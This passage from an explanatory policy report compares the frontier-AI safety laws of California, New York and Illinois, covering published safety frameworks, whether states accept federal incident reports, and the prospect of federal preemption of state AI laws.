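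Similar laws reduce the need for annexes, but they also make it harder to tell why a company publishes one framework for everyone. In 2026, Illinois didn't require a safety framework, so people there could read one only because companies had published it for other reasons. Illinois law will require one from 2028. The published text may not change, but the Illinois Attorney General will be able to sue a company that doesn't follow it. A single framework for the three states will then be evidence of de jure spread, and will no longer show what companies would do in Illinois by choice.

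According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop or operate at least partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no such limit. The difference will rarely matter for models sold across the United States.

### Accepting another government's filing

California allows its Office of Emergency Services to accept federal incident reports in place of state ones. The office must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, but it violates California law if it fails to do so. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become legally binding on companies that choose it.

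New York's rule is almost the same as California's, but the developer must also send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it. In Illinois, a company that meets a designated federal standard complies with the whole Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this mechanism broader than the other two, but it will be harder to use, because the federal standard must also match the state's rules on assessing catastrophic risk and on independent audits. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, California and New York could accept the federal reports, but Illinois couldn't.

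None of these clauses lets a state accept a report made to another state or to the EU. In the Lyon example, the company would get no credit in California for the longer report it sent to Brussels. A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly would accept European rules for one of its duties. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet that duty by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for codes of practice.

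The main argument for such clauses is that a company dealing with a dangerous model should spend its time on the model, not on four versions of the same report. But a state that accepts a report filed with another government depends on that government to pass it on, and may learn of the danger too late. New York avoids most of this problem by requiring a copy, which takes the company almost no work to send.

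### Federal preemption

Congress could remove the differences between states by preempting their laws, or overriding them with a federal one. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

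No federal law had overridden the Acts in California, New York and Illinois by July 2026. Wilson Sonsini wrote that month that the federal government hadn't challenged the California and New York Acts, but that the audit requirement might make Illinois's Act more vulnerable.

The administration argues that burdensome state laws hold back American companies in a race with China, and that a single national law would cost less to follow. CSIS replies that the states have been useful test beds. Their most demanding proposals failed, while the laws that passed largely fit the administration's aims, such as preventing attacks with AI-designed weapons. Illinois has barred its cities from regulating frontier models.

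The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for published documents than for filings. A company can publish nearly the same framework for all three states, but it has to report to three sets of officials under two different deadlines and pay fees in two states. A federal law that replaced only the state filing requirements would save companies much of this duplicated work without taking any published documents offline.

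Federal preemption could affect readers abroad if it ended the states' publication requirements. CSIS finds that the Obernolte and Trahan draft is built around the same core measures as the state laws, so a similar federal requirement might replace the states' requirements. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing those requirements, companies could take down their frameworks or stop updating them. The public in Paris and Seoul might then get only the summaries that the EU Code sometimes requires.
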